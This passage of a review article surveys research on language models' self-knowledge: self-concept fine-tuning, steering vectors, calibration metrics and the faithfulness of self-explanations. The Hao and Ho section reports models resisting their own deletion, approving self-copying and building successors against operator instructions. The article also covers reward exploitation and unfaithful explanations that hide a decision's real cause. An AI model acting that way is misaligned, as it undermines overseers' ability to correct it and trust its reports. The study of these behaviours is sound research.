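Kang and colleagues removed a description of the model from their standard instructions. In it, they had told the model that it was a compliance-aware assistant for whom rules are non-negotiable, and had included three invented memories of resisting pressure. Without this text, Gemma's compliance fell by 5.8 percentage points, while GLM's and DeepSeek's hardly changed. All three models still promised to comply.

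### Training on descriptions alone

Separate sessions keep an earlier statement out of the context, but a statement can also shape a model through its training data. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested this by teaching models what the word "I" refers to. They fine-tuned five open models on one of five answers:

- the model's weights
- the running process and its current context
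- the whole family of related models
- the model's goal
- its stable preferences

For each answer, they wrote 1,200 short dialogues that explained what counts as the same self and when that self ends. For example, a model trained to identify with its weights learned that it ends when those weights no longer exist anywhere. The dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments, and another model checked each one for these.

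Hao and Ho then presented scenarios in which a maintainer proposed to end one of these five things permanently while keeping the others. They also asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere would be the model itself, and whether the model approved of making another copy with no practical benefit.

| The model identifies with | Change in how often it rejects ending that thing | Says an identical copy is itself | Approves of copying itself |
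|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 points | 70% | 53% |
| Running process | +52 points | 0% | 24% |
| Model family | +27 points | 39% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 points | 80% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 83% | 45% |
| Nothing in particular (untrained) | – | under 1% | 15% |

The models also had to choose which three of the five things to carry over to a new deployment. Across the rejection scenarios and two measures of these choices, 72 of 75 comparisons with the untrained models went in the predicted direction. When a proposal concerned something the model did not identify with, the average rejection rate fell in 14 of 20 cases, so the training did not make models resist change in general.

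The effect extended to decisions about other models. When asked to configure a more capable successor, untrained models chose, in 96% of answers, one that would follow the operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers, against the operator's instructions.

So changing what models said about themselves changed their choices, even though the training data recommended no choice and the context contained no earlier statement. If an evaluator asked such a model whether it would object to losing its weights and then ran the scenario in a separate session, its answer would probably match its behaviour. The match would be specific to that model, but it would exist because the same training had produced both.

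These choices were answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and no model actually deleted, copied or built anything. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. If a model answers "I end when these weights are deleted" and then rejects a proposal to delete them, this may show only that its answers to closely related questions are consistent.

### Changing words and behaviour from the inside

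The results were quite different in an experiment where the behaviour was further removed from the words. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used steering vectors, the lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, to make four small open models more or less inclined to take risks. They built the vectors from three kinds of material:

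- descriptions of personality traits, such as seeking thrills
- the model's own choices, comparing situations in which it took more risk with those in which it took less
- direct instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game

They added each vector while the model filled in two questionnaires about personality and risky activities and, separately, while it played two games. One was the card game, and in the other the player pumps up a balloon to earn more money but loses it if the balloon bursts. An effect counted only if it was much larger than the effects of random vectors. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test met this threshold.

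| Source of the vector | Changed self-reports | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices | Weak and inconsistent effects | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions for the game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

The vectors from trait descriptions made models describe themselves as bigger risk-takers but had little effect on how they played. The vectors from the models' own choices changed how they played but hardly changed their self-descriptions. Only the instructions affected both, and most of their effect on behaviour came from superficial features such as a preference for larger quantities. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed these features, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

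Combining two vectors could also make a model report more risk-taking while actually taking fewer risks, or the reverse. This worked for 69% to 89% of the combinations tested, depending on the model.

In the two-way test, neither the statement nor the behaviour followed the other. But the evidence that the statement didn't follow the behaviour is weaker. The vectors built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they had not made the model a risk-taker in general. A model that still described its attitude to risk as before may therefore have been right. It would have been fairer to ask how many cards it was likely to turn over in this game.

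The failure of trait descriptions to change behaviour is harder to explain away, although it was shown for only one trait and in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Hao and Ho's training may have succeeded where these vectors failed because thousands of weight updates are a stronger intervention than a single vector. It probably also helped that their scenarios were about what the training had described, whereas nothing in a card game reminds the player that it is supposed to be a thrill-seeker. Slama and colleagues found a similar contrast between donation advice and agentic tasks.

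### The fixed-point problem

If models have little self-knowledge, developers can measure their tendencies and train them to report the results. But the same weights produce both the reports and the behaviour, so training one can change the other.

Suppose a model gives in to 30% of users who dispute a correct answer. Its developers fine-tune it to answer "30%" when asked how often it does this. It now says "30%" but gives in 45% of the time. Its report accurately describes the model as it was before the training.

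The developers could return to the original model and train it to say "45%" instead, but this might change the behaviour again. Let f(x) be the rate at which the model gives in after they have trained it to report x%. They need a rate for which

f(x) = x

which mathematicians call a fixed point. If f(x) = 33 + 0.4x, for example, training the model to report 30% produces a rate of 45%, training it to report 45% produces 51%, and training it to report 51% produces 53.4%. The numbers approach 55%, where report and behaviour agree. But if each additional point in the report raised the behaviour by more than one point, every round would take the developers further from agreement.

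Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on their own measured behaviour and then measured the behaviour again. They chose the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". This gap differs a lot between models, so generic knowledge would be of little use. In the training examples, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The test used 40 categories of questions left out of training.

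| Model | Self-prediction before training | Self-prediction after training | Match with old behaviour after training | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but their behaviour also changed. Gemma changed little and came close to a fixed point after one round. Llama changed most, and Blandfort and Pawar conclude that it partly describes the model it used to be. The correlations support this description better for Qwen, whose predictions fit its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour, whereas Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour more closely.

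However, correlations can miss the problem. If training raised a model's rate by 15 points in every category, its old reports would still correlate perfectly with its new behaviour, even though each would be 15 points too low.

Training can also make a model's self-reports more accurate by making it behave more like other models. On DiscrimEval, which measures whether models favour some applicants over others, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after this training. But the average behaviour of other models, which doesn't depend on Llama's self-reports, also became a better predictor of Llama's behaviour, by 0.13. More than half of the improvement may therefore have come from Llama's behaviour becoming more typical.

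Blandfort and Pawar used Binder and colleagues' approach of teaching models to predict single replies, training Llama on 30,000 examples. Its accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its reports about its general tendencies hardly improved, from +0.18 to +0.19.

Even a model that has reached a fixed point may only have memorised a number. Developers could test this by changing its behaviour again, using training data that includes no statements about its rates. If the model kept reporting 55% however its behaviour changed, the report would no longer depend on the behaviour.

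### Knowing by deciding

The influence of a statement on behaviour, which has so far looked like a flaw in the experiment, is often the normal way for people to know what they will do. Somebody who says "I'm going to bed at midnight" has usually decided to do it, rather than predicted it from their past bedtimes. Anscombe observed that "You won't, because I'm going to stop you" contradicts this person in a way that "You won't, because you never keep such resolutions" does not.

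Anscombe called people's knowledge of their own intentional actions practical, and described it as "the cause of what it understands". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), she meant that an intentional action would not be what it is without this knowledge, not that the knowledge triggers the action. *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do* (Peacocke, 2018) similarly argues that people can ascribe an intention to themselves by making a decision, although Peacocke thinks that this alone does not fully explain why they know they have the intention.

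On this view, a model that stands firm because it said it would might know what it will do in much the same way. Testing it in a separate session would be like asking people about their plans, erasing their memory and then faulting them for not carrying out the plans.

This is a fair objection to treating all conformity as an artefact, but it applies only if the model's statement expresses a decision, and decisions respond to reasons. The models in the sycophancy experiment tended to adopt whichever policy the questionnaire described, which looks more like going along with the question. An evaluator could test for decisions by changing the reasons, for example by telling the model that the user is an expert on the subject, and checking whether the stated intention and the behaviour both change sensibly.

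It should also matter whether the model made the decision itself. Armstrong's models were influenced by answers that somebody else had put in their turn. If a planted decision influences a model as strongly as one it reached by weighing the options, the model is probably continuing the text rather than carrying out an intention.

A decision also has to last until it is time to act. The philosopher Michael Bratman (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) describes intentions as plans that people tend to keep without reconsidering, and that guide how they choose the means to their ends. A model with such an intention would keep to it if a user merely repeated a demand, but could revise it if given a good reason. If it failed to do what it intended, it would treat the behaviour as the mistake, as the shopper does with the wrong item in the basket. An occasional broken promise,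 like those in Kang and colleagues' experiment, would not rule out intentions, since people break promises too.

Even a model that met all these conditions would have practical knowledge only of things it can decide. It can decide to refuse a request, but not how often it will misread code or favour one applicant over another without noticing. Even for things the model can decide, an evaluator needs the detective's list for many purposes. Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop gambling. Someone thinking of lending him money would still want to know how often he has gone back to it. A developer who wants to know how often a model will give in over the next million conversations has the same need, and the added difficulty that the model's decision in one conversation does not carry over to the others.

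## Calibration: knowing when an answer is likely to be right

When a model says it is 80% sure of a factual answer, it can only be making a forecast, because it can't make the answer correct by deciding that it is. Evaluators check this forecast against the facts rather than against the model's behaviour, as they would for a self-prediction. A model might predict its own answer perfectly and still misjudge whether that answer is right.

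### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bands by confidence, such as 50–59% and 60–69%, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in band b. The other two terms are the average confidence in that band and the share of its answers that are correct. Zero is the best score.

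Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 70% confidence in each answer, and gets 70 right. All its answers fall into one band, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is zero. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

This model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1 and chance is 0.5. The model gives every answer 70% confidence, so every pair is a tie and it scores 0.5.

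The table compares it with two other models that also get 70 of 100 questions right. The second row follows an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026).

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

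The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the best expected score by stating its actual confidence. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score, but it also depends on accuracy, since a model that is always right and always says "100%" scores zero.

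Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. From a record of the second model's answers, a user could learn that "99%" means "wrong", but reinterpreting the first model's stated confidence in this way would not help.

A recent test of mathematical research produced a milder version of the second row. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give its estimate for each. They excluded 13, mostly because they had already been solved or were unclear. The average estimate for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50%"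 every time.

Yet its AUROC was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the estimates to choose which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some on closely related problems. Khaitan and colleagues also did not ask another model or a mathematician to rank the same conjectures, so the ranking may reflect how hard the problems looked to anyone in the field.

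### Confidence relative to ability

AUROC can mislead when evaluators compare models of different ability. In signal detection theory, the choice between two answers depends on which side of a threshold the evidence falls, and confidence is the distance from that threshold. A model that is good at a task usually has evidence far from the threshold when it is right and close to it when it is wrong, so its confidence will separate right from wrong answers well even if that confidence only moderately reflects the evidence.

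A measure called meta-d′ corrects for this. An ideal observer bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its answer, and meta-d′ is the sensitivity, or d′, that such an observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the model's actual d′ on the task. If a model has a d′ of 2, but its ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75.

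Servajean and Servajean applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether somebody had deleted a "the" from it. Every M-ratio was between 0.5 and 1, so the confidence ratings reflected much of the information behind the answers, but not all of it.

The measure only works for tasks with two possible answers. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli explains that if researchers apply it to open-ended questions, they calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of right and wrong answers, so the ratio is near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli had made this mistake in an earlier version of the study. The current version measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is removed by knowing the model's confidence. For four small open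 models answering trivia questions, the share was between 15% and 30%, and the most accurate model had the least informative confidence.

Cacioli also had to correct the grading. The original program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, mainly because it did not recognise a correct name inside a longer sentence. After the correction, Mistral's model fell from first to third of four on this measure, which shows that grading errors can look like differences in self-knowledge.

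### "Know what they know"

The claim that models know what they know goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, asked it whether the answer was correct, and used the probability it assigned to "yes", called P(True), as its confidence. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) reports that P(True) correlated with accuracy in sufficiently large models. A related measure, P(IK), short for "I know", predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly.

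"Knowing" here means that the model tends to be more confident in its answers when they are correct. A teacher's confidence in a pupil's answers would also be higher when they are correct, because the teacher can check them.

In 2026, calibration still varied greatly between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how well models answered questions from evidence and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Both companies have since released newer models.

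ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 slightly older models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were about physical scenarios or arithmetic, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a street corner in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and saying "25%" each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's newer models.

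Some apparent progress in calibration is actually progress in self-consistency. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer models' judgments fit their stated confidence better than older models' judgments do. This means that two outputs of the same model agree more closely, but both could still be wrong.

### Whether a model is the best judge of its own answers

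A model might have good calibration and good discrimination only because it can tell hard questions from easy ones. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also have information about themselves by training them to predict which MMLU questions they and other models would answer correctly. The predictor saw both the question and the answer in one condition, and only the question in the other. The table shows the AUROC for two models of about the same size.

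| Predictor | Whose answers | Answer visible | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B's | .875 | .753 |
| Llama3-70B | Its own | .788 | .747 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Its own | .838 | .763 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B's | .784 | .732 |

When the answers were visible, Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since a model that knows the right answer can simply check. When the answers were hidden, the two were about equally good at predicting Llama's success. (Their accuracy, about 78%, is no guide here, because always predicting that Llama would be right would have been equally accurate.)

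Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, though their results don't rule out a small amount. With answers hidden, the average AUROC was .755 when the two models predicted their own correctness and .743 when they predicted each other's. Two pairs of smaller models showed differences of .009 and .005 in the same direction. Such small differences could be due to chance. MMLU is also poorly suited to detecting a self-advantage because models tend to find the same subjects hard, as Blandfort and Pawar's estimates showed.

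In practice, another model can estimate confidence in a model's answers better than the model itself. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models. It then predicted which of Llama3-70B's answers were right with an AUROC of .849, compared with .584 for Llama's own P(True). But the comparison favours Qwen3-8B, because it was trained on Llama's record.

### Questions on which models disagree

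*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests can hide privileged information because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. In its data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

Suppose models A and B agree in this sense on 800 of 1,000 questions. An outside observer knows whether B will be right on each question but has no information about A. If the observer uses B's success as the forecast for A, the forecast is right 80% of the time. Now suppose that A can predict its own success with 80% accuracy, using a signal of its own. The two forecasts are equally accurate, although only A's depends on information about A. On the 200 questions where the models differ, the observer's forecast is always wrong, while A's may still be right.

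Ashuach and colleagues tested this without asking the models for their confidence. They recorded each model's activations after it read a question and before it answered, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those activations whether a particular model would answer correctly. A self-probe uses the activations of the model whose success it predicts, and an external probe uses another model's. The main experiment covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems.

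Self-probes had no consistent advantage over the best external probe across all questions, but they did better on the questions where the models disagreed, in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. This advantage was near zero in the models' early layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with it coming from the model retrieving, or failing to retrieve, a particular fact. Self-probes had no such advantage in maths. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the structure of a maths problem largely determines its difficulty, and that any model can detect that structure.

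The factual advantage is very small. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as a possible source for the external probes, the self-probes of the three original models led by only .015 to .034 AUROC. Judging from the figures, these self-probes scored only about .50 to .57 on the disputed questions, where .50 is chance.

Restricting the test to disagreements may also exaggerate the advantage, because it selects the questions on which B's success is a misleading guide to A's. But this is unlikely to explain the whole result. The selection hurts an external probe only if B's activations carry information about B's success in particular, and that would itself be privileged information.

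So the models seem to contain a little information, unavailable to outsiders, about which facts they will get right. Extracting this information with a probe doesn't show that the model can report it or act on it.

### Agreement among samples

Many companies don't provide their models' token probabilities, so some researchers ask a model the same question several times and treat the share of matching answers as its confidence. This method detects errors that vary from run to run, but it misses systematic errors because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

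Suppose a model treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, without the exception that century years must be divisible by 400. An evaluator asks it about 100 different years, 20 times each, and ten of them are years such as 1900. The model gives the same answer all 20 times for every year, so its confidence by this measure is always 100%. It gets those ten years wrong and the other 90 right. Its ECE is 0.10, which looks good, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for 1900 as for 1904. More samples would not help, since the answers never vary. Tan and colleagues found many real errors of this kind in their work on self-consistent errors, discussed earlier.

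Training on agreement can entrench such errors. In *KnowRL* (2025), Kale and Dhami tried to teach two small models to recognise the limits of their abilities. Each model invents a task that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges the task's feasibility eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that match the majority, so six out of eight gives 0.75. Nobody checks whether the model can do the task, so a model that called every task feasible would receive the full reward.

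Kale and Dhami noticed that the models exploited the reward by inventing tasks that were too simple or too complicated, so they filtered those tasks out. After training, Llama-3.1-8B's score on their main test rose from 33.6% to 43.1%. This test measures whether the model's later judgment of a task matches its judgment when it invented the task, so it is another measure of self-consistency.

Kale and Dhami's second test uses an outside standard, the labels on 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. The score, F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Llama's F1 rose from 56.1% to 63.1%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 62.2% to 68.3%. If they calculated F1 in this usual way, a model that called every question unanswerable would score 66.7%. The labels are also the same for every model, so a model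 could get a perfect score from general knowledge of which questions have answers.

Feasibility judgments can also change when the task changes only slightly. In *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), Kale and Nadadur asked four models to invent scientific and technical tasks they could solve, and to confirm in a second check that they could solve them. The researchers then swapped technical terms for others from the same field, translated the instructions into another language and changed the numbers by about 15%. The models rejected between 46% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 79% (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) of the altered tasks as infeasible.

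Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had been confident because they remembered solutions to similar problems. They infer this from the changed judgments and did not measure memorisation. Some alterations may have made a task incoherent, in which case the models were right to reject it, and Kale and Nadadur checked only a tenth of the tasks by hand. The study is still a good reason to vary the wording when measuring agreement, since a model may judge a familiar problem the same way every time but judge a similar one differently.

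### Acting on confidence

A model's stated confidence may have little influence on what it does next. Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 reasoning and maths questions. After each answer, they tried three follow-ups in separate conversations: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" and a request for a confidence rating from 1 to 100. Their confidence score adds the rating when the answer is right, subtracts it when the answer is wrong, and averages the results. The last column shows what each model would have scored if its rating had always been 100.

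| Model | Right at first | Abandoned after "Are you sure?" | Abandoned after "You are wrong!" | Confidence score | Always "100" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 | +69.0 | +69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 | +42.7 | +33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 | +39.4 | +31.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 | −8.9 | −27.0 |

GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its correct answers after a mild follow-up question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed most of its correct answers after a flat contradiction, though neither follow-up contained any evidence.

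The confidence score, which Saadat and Nemzer call a measure of calibration, mostly reflects accuracy. A model maximises it by giving a confidence of 100 whenever its answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so the score rewards overconfidence. Gemini ranked first, but it could have earned the same score by giving every answer the same confidence.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models act on their confidence, without asking them to report it. The design follows experiments in which animals can skip a trial when they are uncertain. A model first sees how a teammate did on similar questions. It then gets a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible for the team.

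Ackerman had recorded each model's answers to the same questions beforehand. A model that acts on its confidence should delegate the questions it had got wrong more often than those it had got right. But delegating questions that look hard to anybody could produce the same pattern, so Ackerman statistically controlled for features such as topic and length. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

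Many of the 17 models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong than ones they had got right, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3. A model can be confident in a wrong answer, so errors are an imperfect sign of low confidence. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman therefore also used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

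The models often followed misleading cues instead. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for instance, tended to delegate questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them. Some were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever did better with its teammate than the better of the two would have done alone. It did so on two of the question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

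These results are some of the best evidence that models use an internal signal of confidence, because the game does not require a statement that a model could copy from human writing. They are weaker evidence that the signal is about the model in particular, because Ackerman controlled for several visible signs of difficulty but did not test whether another model's uncertainty predicts the same decisions. It might predict them fairly well, since models often fail on the same questions.

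In a second game, Ackerman told the models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said. Only three models, all from OpenAI, changed their answers more often than usual on both question sets in a way that other strategies could not explain. OpenAI's models had mostly been too reluctant to delegate in the first game, so predicting an answer and acting on doubts about it seem to be separate abilities.

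Claude Opus 4.1 often explained its delegation decisions without being asked. Its explanations frequently contradicted one another from question to question, which Ackerman takes as a sign that no real internal signal was guiding the decisions.

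## Acting in line with stated reasons

Ackerman doubted Claude Opus 4.1's explanations because they contradicted one another. But a perfectly coherent set of explanations could still leave out the real reasons for a model's answers. Someone who trusts a model's explanation may be relying on any of three claims:

- The explanation reports what caused the answer. Researchers call this faithfulness.
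- The explanation lets an observer predict how the model will answer related questions.
- The model's later conduct agrees with the explanation.

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. The model rejects an applicant who earns £28,000 because of the applicant's postcode, and would have approved the same application from a different address. When the bank asks why, the model replies that it requires an income of at least £30,000. The bank then submits ten more applications in the same conversation, with the explanation still in the context, and the model approves everyone who earns more than £30,000 and rejects everyone who earns less.

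The model later acts exactly as its stated reason implies, but that reason did not cause the first rejection. In a new conversation the model would go back to deciding by postcode, so the explanation would also mislead anyone trying to predict those decisions.

An explanation can correctly predict decisions in new conversations and still be unfaithful. If nearly everybody in the disfavoured postcodes earns less than £30,000 and nearly everybody else earns more, the income rule will predict most decisions even though income has no effect on them. Only an unusual applicant, such as a high earner from a disfavoured postcode, would reveal this. Conversely, "I rejected the application because of the income" could be true but of little use for prediction, because it doesn't include an income threshold.

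### Checking explanations in a new conversation

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used consistency between a model's explanation and its later answers as evidence of faithfulness. In one of their examples, the check went as follows:

1. They asked Llama 2 70B whether a candidate was a good fit for a senior software engineering job. It answered "no".
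2. They asked it to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would answer "yes". It replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science.
3. They gave it the edited résumé in a new conversation. It answered "yes", so they counted the explanation as faithful.

The new conversation rules out in-context influence. Madsen and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation in this way:

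| Explanation | What the model provides | What it must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | An edited text that should get the opposite answer | Give the opposite answer |
| Feature attribution | A list of the words it needs in order to answer | Fail to classify the text once those words are blacked out |
| Redaction | The text with the important words already blacked out | Fail to classify this text |

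The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. In judging whether a film review was positive, Llama 2 did best with counterfactuals, Mistral 7B with feature attribution and Falcon 40B with redaction. Madsen and colleagues concluded that users should not trust self-explanations in general. These models are several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers kept using the method. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) relied primarily on these checks to score faithfulness.

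A model can pass these checks without knowing anything about itself. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanations would be consistent if it imitated people well enough both in classifying a text and in editing it. In the résumé example, general knowledge of what recruiters want could produce both the edit and the new verdict. It also made little difference whether the prompts asked Llama 2 70B how it would classify a text or how a human would. A model could also pass the redaction check by blacking out the whole text, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen.

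### The argument that such tests measure self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind do not measure faithfulness at all. Their argument has five premises:

1. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the answer.
2. The usual tests examine only outputs. They edit the question or the chain of thought, then check whether the model's answers and explanations still fit together.
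3. Outputs can fit together even if one process produced the answer and a different one produced the explanation. The two processes may not even use the same weights.
4. A pass is always provisional, because an edit that nobody has tried may still expose an inconsistency.
5. Researchers cannot validate the tests against explanations known to be faithful, because they don't know the model's true reasons. If they did, they would not need the explanation.

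They conclude that the tests measure the self-consistency of a model's outputs, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

To support this, Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows how often six of the tests classified explanations from two of the models as faithful. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

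| Test | Result that counts as faithful | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words into the question | The explanation mentions the words if they change the answer | 65% | 58% |
| Suggest a wrong answer | The explanation mentions the suggestion if it changes the answer | 1% | 100% |
| Cut the chain of thought short | The answer changes | 53% | 0% |
| Replace the chain of thought with dots | The answer changes | 57% | 0% |
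| Add a mistake to the chain of thought | The answer changes | 58% | 0% |
| Reword the start of the chain of thought | The answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |

Most of the edits hardly affected the answers of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. It therefore scored 100% on tests that count an unchanged answer as faithful and 0% on tests that count a changed answer as faithful. Both scores are little evidence of whether its explanations were faithful.

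The disagreement proves that the tests cannot all measure the same thing, but one of them could still measure faithfulness. The third premise is therefore the important one, and it is correct. In the loan example, one process rejected the applicant based on postcode and another produced a respectable reason, yet the later outputs were entirely consistent.

Failing a test is not conclusive either. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model can't be expected to mention a hint it didn't recognise as a hint. An inserted word may also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the question.

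However, experiments on inputs and outputs can reveal causes. If the bank changes only the postcode, repeats the request in many new conversations and finds that the decision reliably changes, the postcode affects the decision, and any explanation that says otherwise is false. The bank would still not know the steps by which the postcode affects the decision.

How much a consistency check proves depends on the kind of explanation being checked. "I would say yes if the candidate had a computer science degree" is a self-prediction, which the check used by Madsen and colleagues tests directly. The same check does not test an explanation like "I said no because a biologist would struggle with the work", which is a claim about the model's reasoning.

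### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP, a measure that compares how much each word of the question contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It does not require editing the question.

The measure uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Here the players are the tokens of the question. The researchers hide different combinations of tokens and record how the probability of the model's output changes. A token's Shapley value is its average effect over these combinations, and can be positive or negative. The calculation then has three steps:

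1. Divide each token's value by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives its share of the total influence on the answer.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the shares.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares. It is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the postcode, income and occupation have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the loan decision, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the explanation. The similarity is

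(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (√0.54 × √0.66) ≈ 0.40

so the explanation depends on rather different information from the decision. On the task in the table above, the 11 models scored between −0.11 and 0.18 for explanations given after the answer. Versions trained as chat assistants often scored higher than the base versions, and size made no clear difference. Like the results from Madsen and colleagues, these scores describe models that developers have long since replaced.

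Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as a step towards measuring faithfulness, but they class it as another measure of self-consistency. A high score does not show that an explanation is faithful, because the decision and the explanation can depend on the same words but use them differently. For example, if the model explained its rejection by saying "I gave no weight to the postcode", the postcode might contribute heavily to both the decision and the explanation. The score would then be high even though the explanation was false.

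### Explanations as an aid to prediction

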